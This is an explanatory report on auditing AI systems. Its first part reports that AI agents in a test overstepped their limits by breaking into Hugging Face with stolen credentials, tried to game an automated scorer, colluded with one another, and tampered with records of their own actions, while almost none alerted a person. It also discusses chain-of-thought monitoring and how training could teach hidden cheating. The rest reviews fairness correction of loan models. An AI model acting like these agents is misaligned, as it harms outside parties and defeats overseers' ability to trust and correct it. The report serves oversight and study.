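Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read a million words, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. It searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents, deceiving people or considering alerting a human. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. More copies of the model then studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The investigators also read some passages themselves,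 usually ones that these copies had picked out.

### What the reasoning added to the actions

A log of actions would have shown agents breaking into Hugging Face and looking through private datasets. The obvious explanation is that they wanted the test answers, and in late July The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that as their goal.

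The chains of thought pointed to a different main motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not reached its answer in the intended way. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

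The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had reached their answers, so they could simply have submitted them. A developer can't see a false belief like this in a log of actions, but needs to know about it to choose a repair. For example, guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

An AI analyst tagged the reasons written by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the most common were these:

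| Reason given in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |

The analyst judged that the primary motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators as saying that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. The tags support this, but they also show that most agents were interested in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail.

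The reasoning also showed that some agents knew the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. This makes an innocent misunderstanding unlikely, although the search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts and can't show how many agents knew.

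Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A log of actions would not have shown why either held back.

In the full set of transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to contact anyone, but did not look for one. A developer could test whether agents would report such activity if they were told to and given a simple way to do it.

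Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test but could give the others useful information. In a log, these experiments might have looked like a series of crashes, but the agents' reasoning showed that several had considered the harm to their own chances and gone ahead, often because they believed they would fail anyway. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour. The investigators could not pursue the idea because the agreed scope did not cover the causes of the behaviour in training.

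### Are the chains of thought faithful?

All these findings assume that the agents acted for the reasons they wrote down. Some evidence supports this. The text was openly incriminating, and the agents seemed not to expect the scorer to read it. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but a search for plans to manipulate their own chains of thought found none.

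But an agent can write "peers doing it" to justify something it would have done anyway. For a stronger test, researchers could run the agents again with one thing changed, such as telling them that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents then submitted their answers without attacking Hugging Face, their stated motive was probably the real one.

The investigators could not run that test on the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The table therefore shows what the agents wrote, which is good but not conclusive evidence of their motives.

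A lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than an open admission. The AI analysts found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about hiding from people. That doesn't rule out a wish to deceive people, because a model may not write down every reason for what it does.

The text was also hard to understand because agents wrote in clipped phrases and used names they had invented. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. In the published report, the investigators mark the parts of paraphrased passages they were not sure they had understood.

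Training models to write more acceptable reasoning could teach them to hide their faults. Suppose a task is impossible to pass honestly, and training gives a model one point for passing. An honest attempt earns 0 and a successful cheat earns 1. If the developer subtracts a point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, a model that cheats openly also earns 0, but one that cheats without mentioning it still earns 1. Training then favours hidden cheating, and the developer loses the text that would have exposed it.

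OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. METR isn't sure, but suggests this may be why the agents showed no concern about the scorer reading theirs. Training on a chain of thought can make it less useful for checking whether a fault has been corrected. The leaf classifier had a milder version of this problem, because correcting it also made its heatmaps weaker evidence that the correction had worked. Auditors can use a chain of thought to find a fault, but developers should correct the fault without training on the chain of thought, for instance by changing the tasks or what training rewards, so that the reasoning remains useful for checking the result.

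### Missing and altered records

OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators had to find out how much was missing. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. To check this sample, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of those to an agent in the sample. OpenAI traced six of the 15 with a more detailed search, then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent. Allowing for missed matches, the sample held about 25 to 30 per cent of the messages about the attack.

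After METR reported this problem in a draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected these with a simple rule designed to find every agent that used the main message board that week. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the AI analysts traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. The agents in the larger set therefore probably wrote more than 95 per cent of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR estimates that the set records a bit over 90 per cent of the board's activity.

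With the larger set, the investigators could follow projects from one agent to another, and they found that agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions, always in what appeared to be small tests. METR found no extensive or subtle alterations but could not rule them out, because a successful one might leave no trace.

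There is similar uncertainty about the message board. Agents had gained control of the systems that stored it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, since it saw several attempts to delete or edit them but none that succeeded. However, METR had no transcripts from the days just before the copy was made. An auditor could be more confident in a copy that the agents could never have reached.

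### Errors by the AI analysts

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst, because about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

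The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it.

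METR didn't catch any of the AI analysts lying, but doubts it would have noticed if they had. It believes human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but could not have covered so much material in six days. AI auditors also misread evidence in the experiments with planted goals, but the researchers could check the auditors' conclusions against a known answer. The investigators had no such answer, so to check the analysis they would have had to repeat it with a different developer's model or read a random sample of transcripts in full.

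Direct quotations show that at least some agents knew the attack was out of scope, so the errors matter less for that finding. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is based mainly on the analysts' searches, and a bias in the agents' favour could have hidden counterexamples.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI had made a partial repair just before the attack. In June, agents had been leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and one had gained administrator access to it. On 4 July, their heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI paused several tests, fixed the weakness that had given the agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. It let testing resume on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again, and by 13 July they had regained administrator access. The repair had removed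 one weakness, but the agents still had a way to communicate and still tended to cheat on impossible tasks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the testing. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. By then the agents had written pages of incriminating reasoning, but the company's monitoring had not alerted the people running the test to it.

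OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as METR's, sets out a plan to strengthen the security of research systems, monitor more chains of thought, change how models are trained and audited, and centralise the response to incidents. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the plan includes isolating the environments in which agents run, restricting their internet access, controlling access to the models' weights and using more computing power for monitoring.

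Most of these measures limit what a misbehaving agent can do or help people notice misbehaviour sooner. The changes to training are meant to correct the agents themselves. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If so, correcting those rewards addresses a likely cause of the misbehaviour. The test was probably another cause. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 per cent.

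METR did not check any of this. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the causes in training and the planned remedies, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI also worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to confirm what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). The two reports of 26 August therefore contain an outside diagnosis and the developer's list of changes, but no outside test of whether the changes work.

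OpenAI also concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. The models were running with reduced safeguards during the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR thinks one of the missing safeguards, a set of cyberattack filters, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it was not allowed to assess this. A proper test of the safeguards would also need to include misbehaviour unlike the July attack, because developers who know about that attack can build a monitor that detects it but misses other kinds.

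Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that monitoring chains of thought offers much practical protection, because spotting misbehaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising the right alarm among millions. Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts and wrongly flags one in a thousand, raising 1,000 false alarms. If it also catches 700 agents attacking a company, about two alarms in five are real. If only seven agents misbehave and it catches them all, a reviewer has to read about 144 alarms for each real one. Monitoring would probably have exposed an attack as large and as openly discussed as the one in July. Küsters's objection is stronger for a small group of agents that write less about what they are doing.

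### Access and independence

The Decoder describes what METR had said a thorough investigation would need, in a proposal published the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The access it received fell well short:

| What METR had proposed | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, on the last visit |
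| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because causes in training were out of scope |

METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. This investigation established basic facts about one week of activity. It did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

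OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, so the investigators had to paraphrase many of the more than 100 passages in their private version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main research model. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR says it uses this statement to tell readers whether it believes OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe.

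Critics objected that the team was too small, and that OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and withheld the main model. They also pointed out that METR depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next incident. Some argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn instead of accepting these terms. Others wanted the law to give investigators of serious AI incidents the kind of access and independence that crash investigators have.

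METR replies that it needs good working relationships with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating cuts, but that it stands by its substantive claims. This admission is candid, but it partly confirms the critics' point, because readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

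Still, METR had some influence over the terms. After the first visit, it asked for broader data but offered to publish without them if it could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the data would take too long. After METR's next draft showed how incomplete the sample was, OpenAI supplied most of the missing data. Being free to disclose the gaps thus seems to have helped METR get more data.

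But OpenAI was free to refuse. Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web also reports that the rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack. If they are right, the law does not cover failures like this one, in which a model causes harm outside the company before anyone sells it.

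Outside evaluators could also work inside a company before anything goes wrong. With access to internal testing, they could have read the agents' reasoning in June and experimented on the research model before OpenAI shut it down. But without a legal right to stay and publish, they would depend on the company, as METR did.

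## Loan officers and laypeople correct a model for fairness

METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning but had no part in correcting the agents. Outsiders had a larger role in several experiments on fairness, in which members of the public saw how a loan model weighs an applicant's details, marked decisions they considered unfair and proposed changes. This work is the precedent for Baker and Xiang's proposal about safety auditors.

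Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, ran the largest of these experiments. They obtained 1,000 real loan decisions from a financial company, trained a logistic regression model on 700 of them and showed participants its decisions on the other 300. The model used 26 features, such as income, loan amount and nationality. It was not very accurate, scoring 0.618 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. It was also unfair to foreign applicants, a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately.

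### Disparate impact

The researchers measured this unfairness with disparate impact, which compares how often a model accepts two groups:

disparate impact = share of the protected group accepted / share of the other group accepted

Suppose a bank accepts 45 of 100 foreign applicants and 120 of 200 citizens. The acceptance rates are 45 and 60 per cent, so disparate impact, the first rate divided by the second, is 0.75. Nakao and colleagues count anything below 0.8 as discrimination, a threshold they take from US law. The bank could meet the threshold by accepting three more foreign applicants, but it could also do so by rejecting eight of the citizens it had accepted, which wouldn't help any foreign applicants.

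Disparate impact for foreigners was 0.854 in the company's own decisions and 0.718 in the model's, so the model's decisions were worse for foreigners than the ones it had learned from.

### New weights from 230 people

The researchers designed their interface in workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan who had applied for loans. These people wanted to know which details the model used, how much each one counted and what had happened to similar applicants. The finished interface showed the weight of every feature and listed the 300 decisions with the model's confidence in each. Clicking on an application opened a diagram of similar applications and a bar chart of the weights, with stronger colours for the features that had most affected that decision. Participants could mark the decision as fair or unfair and drag a bar to propose a new weight.

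The 388 participants, most of them from Europe, had 20 minutes. They needed no knowledge of lending, but more than half had some experience of programming, AI or statistics, so they were not typical bank customers. On average, each marked 28 decisions as fair and seven as unfair.

Participants objected more often to decisions about foreigners. On average, 24 per cent of the marks on a foreigner's application were "unfair", compared with 16 per cent on a citizen's. Most complaints about foreigners' applications were about rejections, while most complaints about citizens' applications were about acceptances. This suggests that people noticed the bias, although many said they had found no systematic errors. But the pattern may partly reflect how many citizens the model had accepted.

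Of the participants, 230 also proposed new weights, for an average of 3.7 applications each. For each application, the researchers averaged the proposed weights and recalculated the decision. Applications that nobody had changed kept the original weights. Disparate impact across the 300 applications rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the threshold.

The researchers then built a separate model from each person's average weights. Half of the 230 models were fairer than the original, with an average disparate impact of 0.91. The other half were less fair, with an average of 0.63.

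The pooled result is encouraging, but it shows only that people corrected a set of decisions. They did not necessarily repair the model, because each application had its own weights and a new applicant would have none. The researchers also did not report accuracy after the change. This is a serious gap because careless changes can raise disparate impact too. For example, a model that accepts people at random treats both groups alike. A comparison with randomly altered weights would have shown how much of the gain came from people's judgement.

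People may also have changed how the model treated foreigners without meaning to. Those who made the model fairer and those who made it less fair did not differ significantly in the weight they proposed for nationality, but they did differ on other features, including the applicant's credit risk and the type of loan.

### FairHIL

Some of the same researchers designed a tool for loan officers, who know more about lending than the public does. For *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank. The loan officers typically had little formal knowledge of AI or fairness measures, while the data scientists had usually come across some of these measures.

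The researchers used the workshops to develop FairHIL, an interface with seven components for finding unfairness in a model or its training data. They then asked loan officers and data scientists to think aloud while using it, to judge how useful and usable it was. Such a test can help improve the interface, but it can't show whether a loan officer's corrections would make a model fairer.

### Pooled and individual feedback

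Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness*, measured accuracy and several kinds of fairness after retraining a model on people's feedback. They used a public set of loan applications and a boosted-tree model. When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed that application's label, added the relabeled application to the training data and retrained the model.

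In the first experiment, 58 people without a background in AI gave feedback but could not see its effects. In the second, the model retrained after each correction, and 66 people could see how two fairness measures changed and could undo their last correction. The researchers later pooled the feedback from each experiment to train a single model.

The parity ratios below divide the lowest acceptance rate of any group by the highest, much like disparate impact. Consistency measures individual fairness and is higher when similar applicants get the same decision.

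| Model | Accuracy | Parity, gender | Parity, marital status | Parity, age | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, original | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Marks of fair and unfair | 66.1% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Marks of unfair only | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| All marks and new weights | 65.5% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Second experiment, original | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
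| Marks of unfair only | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Marks of unfair and new weights | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Accuracy fell every time, though by less than two percentage points, and individual fairness hardly changed. In the first experiment, group fairness improved slightly, but every ratio stayed below 0.8. These gains are uncertain. For the version that used all the marks, the paper reports a 1.8 per cent rise in the ratio for marital status, but an earlier version of the paper, based on feedback from the same number of people, reported a 3.6 per cent fall.

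Seeing the fairness measures did not improve the pooled results in the second experiment. People's marks raised the ratio for marital status but lowered those for gender and age. Adding their weights lowered all three. Taka and colleagues say the gender ratio changed so slightly that the model still counts as fair, but with the new weights, it fell from 0.85 to 0.78, below the usual threshold.

Adjusting the weights may have worked badly because participants misunderstood what the weights did. In XGBoost, the software the researchers used, a feature's weight affects how often the program considers that feature while building its trees, but doesn't directly set how much the feature counts in a decision. A participant who lowered the weight of gender may therefore have done little to reduce its influence.

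Training a separate model on each person's feedback had different effects from pooling the feedback. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the participants made the ratio for gender worse in their own models. In the second, the average personal model had a lower ratio for age than the original, but the gap in error rates between age groups narrowed by 5 to 7 per cent. In the pooled models, that gap widened by 13 to 24 per cent. The difference may be because everybody saw the applications in the same order, so many people marked the same ones, perhaps in opposite ways.

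Participants held different ideas of fairness, though Taka and colleagues don't report how often two people disagreed about the same decision. Before the second experiment, 31 of the 66 chose the principle that people should get the same treatment whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Another 25 wanted to avoid disadvantaging protected groups disproportionately, and nine wanted similar people to get similar treatment. The interface displayed only measures of group fairness, which best fit the second principle.

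Many people also cared about features that such measures usually ignore. Of the 49 people who proposed weights in the first experiment, 39 changed the weight of car ownership, mostly to reduce it, while 28 changed the weight of gender.

### Tracing unfairness to the training data

A developer may be able to correct the training data instead of the weights. Gopher, which Pradhan and colleagues described in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2022), searches for groups of training records that account for much of a model's bias. It describes each group by a short pattern that a person can read, such as unskilled workers under 25. It scores the group as follows:

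responsibility = (original bias − bias after retraining without the group) / original bias

Suppose a model accepts men 10 percentage points more often than women. If retraining it without a certain 4 per cent of the records reduces the gap to 4 points, those records have a responsibility of 0.6. Retraining the model without each possible group in turn would take too long, so Gopher estimates the effect and discards unpromising patterns early. It can also look for ways to reduce the bias by changing records instead of deleting them.

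Even when the score is high, the records may accurately describe past discrimination or applicants who failed to repay, so a reviewer still has to decide whether removing them is justified.

People can also correct the tests for unfairness. A common automated test changes a person's sex in a record and checks whether the model's output changes. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that explains such outputs and lets users edit the records. In one test of a model that predicts high incomes, changing "male" to "female" turned a favourable prediction into an unfavourable one, but the record still listed the person as a "husband". When the researchers changed this to "wife", the prediction became favourable again, so the test had raised a false alarm. They checked 100 tests by hand and estimated a false alarm rate of 20.4 per cent and a missed case rate of 27.5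 per cent.

They also asked 17 students to turn a man's record into a realistic woman's record that lost the favourable prediction, and nine succeeded. Other students accepted all nine records as realistic, but in half of their 12 reviews they said the record had changed too much. The exercise tested people's ability to find unfairness but not to remove it.

### Corrections to explanations

Methods for correcting a model's explanations can also make the model fairer, as when reviewers used SHIFT to remove gender from a classifier of professions. Another such method, CAIPI, adds altered copies of examples to the training data. *FairCaipi*, by Heidrich and colleagues (2023), adapts CAIPI so that a reviewer can correct unfair predictions and explanations. Heidrich and colleagues report that it did better on both fairness and predictive performance than an established method of adjusting the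 training data.

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two on 1,830 photographs, each of one person whom the first author had labelled male or female. Real people gave the feedback in the loan experiments, but here a program simulated it, using outlines of the people in the photographs to mark everything outside them as irrelevant.

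The researchers corrected the classifier with either pictures it was unsure about or pictures it had classified correctly with high confidence. These are some of the results, with the numbers of errors estimated from the published percentages for a test set of 257 pictures:

| Correction | Accuracy | Errors about women, as a share of all errors | Errors about men | Errors about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
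| None | 74.6% | 53.8% | 30 | 35 |
| CAIPI, one copy of unsure pictures | 75.4% | 52.8% | 30 | 33 |
| CAIPI, five copies of unsure pictures | 71.2% | 48.7% | 38 | 36 |
| CAIPI, five copies of confident pictures | 66.1% | 52.0% | 42 | 45 |
| Gradient penalty, confident pictures | 71.1% | 52.6% | 35 | 39 |
| Combination, one copy of confident pictures | 74.9% | 53.2% | 30 | 34 |

Satriani and colleagues conclude that these methods can make a classifier fairer, because most corrected versions divided the errors more evenly between men and women. But the division can become more even while errors increase for both groups. Their own example of a more balanced classifier, CAIPI with five copies of confident pictures, made about ten more errors about women and about 12 more about men than the uncorrected one. Only two of the 22 corrected versions made fewer errors about women without making more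 about men, and the improvement was one or two pictures.

The heatmaps don't explain the changes in balance well either. The version with the most even errors relied more on the background than the original classifier did. The outlines also included people's clothes, so the feedback could not train the classifier to rely less on clothing.

### Reviewers' own biases

People who correct a model may add their own prejudices to it. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing an experiment by Mallari and colleagues in which a defendant's race affected people's judgements about whether the defendant would reoffend. Nakao and colleagues reply that a small group of machine-learning experts and data scientists designs AI systems, so the public has had almost no control over how those systems affect them. They want laypeople to contribute alongside others, not to be the only judges.

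This is a good reason to consult the public, but developers still need a way to handle harmful corrections. Nakao and colleagues propose screening feedback before using it and showing people how their changes affect fairness measures. Taka and colleagues tried showing people these effects in their second experiment, with mixed results. They also suggest identifying people who consistently give bad feedback, then ignoring either those people or their particular corrections. Heidrich and colleagues report that FairCaipi can help detect bias in the reviewer as well as in the model.

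Screening out bad feedback requires defining it, and Taka and colleagues point out that the definition depends on the chosen measure. If a bank ignored the 115 people whose weights lowered disparate impact, the pooled figure would probably rise. But some of them may have wanted individuals to be treated equally, or loans that borrowers could afford, in which case the bank would be treating a different idea of fairness as a mistake.

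People could instead agree on what to measure before they correct anything. *EARN Fairness* (2024) proposes a procedure in which people review fairness measures and negotiate over them, and describes a trial with 18 people who had no background in AI.

### Criteria written by borrowers

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting people write their own fairness criteria. The study recruited 18 members of the public without training in AI, 12 of whom had previously had a loan approved. Each spent about 95 minutes with a researcher and a logistic regression model of credit risk. Participants first said what fairness meant to them, then learned about eight existing measures and used a program to turn their ideas into tests of the model. If the program could not express an idea, a researcher wrote the code during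 the session.

They produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied an existing measure, eight combined several and six were new measures of the model's decisions. The other 18 were rules about how the model should use its features. One participant, for example, wanted it to ignore gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Only two of the 15 criteria based on an existing measure concerned age or gender. Another of the 15, from a different participant, required that unskilled workers who were good borrowers be as likely to get a good rating as other good borrowers.

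Some criteria would be hard to meet. One participant wanted a model whose prediction would never change if an applicant's gender changed, and which gave men and women the same chance of a good rating. Removing gender from the model would satisfy the first condition, but it would not satisfy the second if, for instance, the women in the data had smaller savings and the model relied on savings. A developer might then have to treat men and women with the same savings differently, which would break the first condition.

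The participants saw how the model scored on their criteria, but they did not correct it. Most of this work comes from the same few researchers. Yuri Nakao and Simone Stumpf worked on this study, the 388-person experiment, FairHIL and the experiments by Taka and colleagues. None of these four projects tested corrections on a model that a bank was using to decide real applications.

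## How debugging for safety differs from debugging for fairness

Baker and Xiang present explanations as the foundation of fairness, robustness and safety. If so, the loan experiments are encouraging for safety too. But in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sorted the claims that 175 articles made about explanations and fairness into seven types, and found that many did not specify which kind of fairness an explanation would improve, how, or for whom. If these claims are too general even for fairness, they are a weak basis for conclusions about safety.

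The two kinds of debugging follow the same steps under different conditions:

| Question | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a fault? | An unjustified difference in how the model treats people or groups | Anything in the model that can cause harm, whoever suffers it |
| Who is entitled to judge it? | The people affected, along with lawmakers and experts, because the answer depends on values | Mainly people who know the hazard, such as doctors or security specialists, though those at risk have a say in how much risk to accept |
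| How do reviewers measure it? | They compare approval or error rates between groups, or decisions about similar people | They count failures, ideally weighted by harm, or time how long it takes to find one |
| How often does it show? | Often in any large batch of decisions | Sometimes once in thousands of cases, or only under attack |
| What does a wrong correction cost? | It shifts the disadvantage to other people or makes decisions less accurate | It can cause the injury it was meant to prevent |
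| Can the system act against the review? | A loan model can't, but its owner can choose flattering explanations | An AI agent can, as when agents altered records of their own actions in July 2026 |

Some of these differences are matters of degree. Unlike a fatal error in a hospital, a bank's wrongful rejection of an application can be reversed, but the applicant may lose a home in the meantime.

### Rare failures and gaps between groups

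Suppose a fault causes one failure in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who inspects n randomly chosen cases will see at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1 of every 10,000 cases, an auditor who inspects 1,000 cases has only a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing a failure. She would need to inspect about 30,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance. If she inspects 1,000 and finds no failure, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true rate.

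Now suppose a loan model approves 60 per cent of 1,000 citizens and 50 per cent of 1,000 foreigners. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.022

The gap of 0.10 is about 4.5 standard errors. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 samples.

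A fairness reviewer can detect a gap in outcomes between groups without reading an explanation. Deck and colleagues cite researchers who argue that fairness audits don't need explanations at all, and counting outcomes may be enough when a regulator cares only about outcomes. Once the gap is known, an explanation can help find its cause. For a rare safety failure, an explanation would have to reveal a fault that has not yet shown up in the outcomes, which is much harder.

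The contrast doesn't always hold. Some safety faults are common. The pneumonia model, for example, lowered the risk score of every patient with asthma. And unfairness to a small group can be as hard to see as a rare failure. With 50 people in each group instead of 1,000, the same ten-point gap is only one standard error, and chance often produces a gap that large. A bank may never receive enough applications from foreign women over 60, for instance, to measure how it treats them.

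A model can treat individuals unfairly without creating a gap in approval rates between groups. If it rejects one woman because of her sex and approves another for the same reason, the two decisions offset each other. In their May 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. A faithful explanation would reveal this difference, which doesn't show up in approval counts.

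### Disagreement over values and over likelihood

Reviewers can agree on every fact about a loan model and still disagree about whether it is fair. Suppose 80 of 100 older applicants would repay a loan, compared with 50 of 100 younger ones. In both groups, the model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't:

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
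| Approved, would repay | 64 | 40 |
| Approved, would not repay | 4 | 10 |
| Total approved out of 100 | 68 | 50 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 94% | 80% |

The model is fair if fairness means treating equally reliable people alike. But its disparate impact ratio is 50/68, or 0.74, below the usual threshold of 0.8. Approved younger applicants are also more likely to default than approved older ones. The bank could reach the threshold by approving five more younger applicants who would repay, but it would then approve 90 per cent of reliable younger applicants and only 80 per cent of reliable older ones.

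Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that when groups repay loans at different rates, a model cannot in general combine equal approval rates, equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for everyone. More data would not remove the conflict between these goals.

Reviewers may also disagree about why the groups differ. Deck and colleagues point out that a rule against using a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, assumes that other differences between groups come from personal choices rather than injustice. Their example is a model that predicts college success from test scores. Wealthier students can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may predict different results in different groups. A model that considers the group could then be fairer than one that ignores it.

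Safety reviewers may agree that an outcome would be terrible but disagree about how likely it is, and evidence can often settle that disagreement. Suppose one auditor thinks a system fails once in 1,000 cases and another thinks it fails once in 10,000. They run 5,000 cases and see no failures. The chance of that result is less than 1 per cent if the first auditor is right and 61 per cent if the second is.

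When safety reviewers disagree, they can often make progress by designing a test on which their predictions differ. This works only if the test cases resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Fairness reviewers usually have to agree on a measure before a test can settle anything. Safety reviewers can disagree about values too, for instance about how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis of sepsis.

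### Features that stand in for sex

Deck and colleagues warn that a sensitive feature's low contribution to a model's decisions is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups. Measuring that contribution is therefore a limited check for discrimination, though a natural one.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, give evidence for both halves of this warning. They trained a model to predict which people earn more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it until sex had no direct influence on its output. The gap between men and women barely changed, falling from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98 per cent of test cases. The retrained model relied more on marital status and on a feature that records family relationships instead.

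The researchers also corrected the original model by training an adjustment that directly reduced the gap. The corrected model still used sex. Together, sex and the relationship feature almost exactly offset the effect of marital status and other features. A reviewer who saw sex in the explanation and removed it could have undone the correction.

Begley and colleagues make such effects visible by dividing the gap among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each feature's share is the change in the gap when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the gap is 0.04 if the model can use only sex, 0.08 if it can use only marital status, and 0.10 if it can use both. Sex adds 0.04 to the gap if it is added first and 0.02 if it is added second, so its share is 0.03. Marital status adds 0.08 if first and 0.06 if second,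 so its share is 0.07.

Each feature's share of the gap always adds up with the others to the whole gap, so a developer can move unfairness from sex to marital status but can't reduce the total without reducing the gap. The method shows a reviewer where to look, but she still has to decide whether marital status is a legitimate reason for a decision.

### Do people notice unfair decisions?

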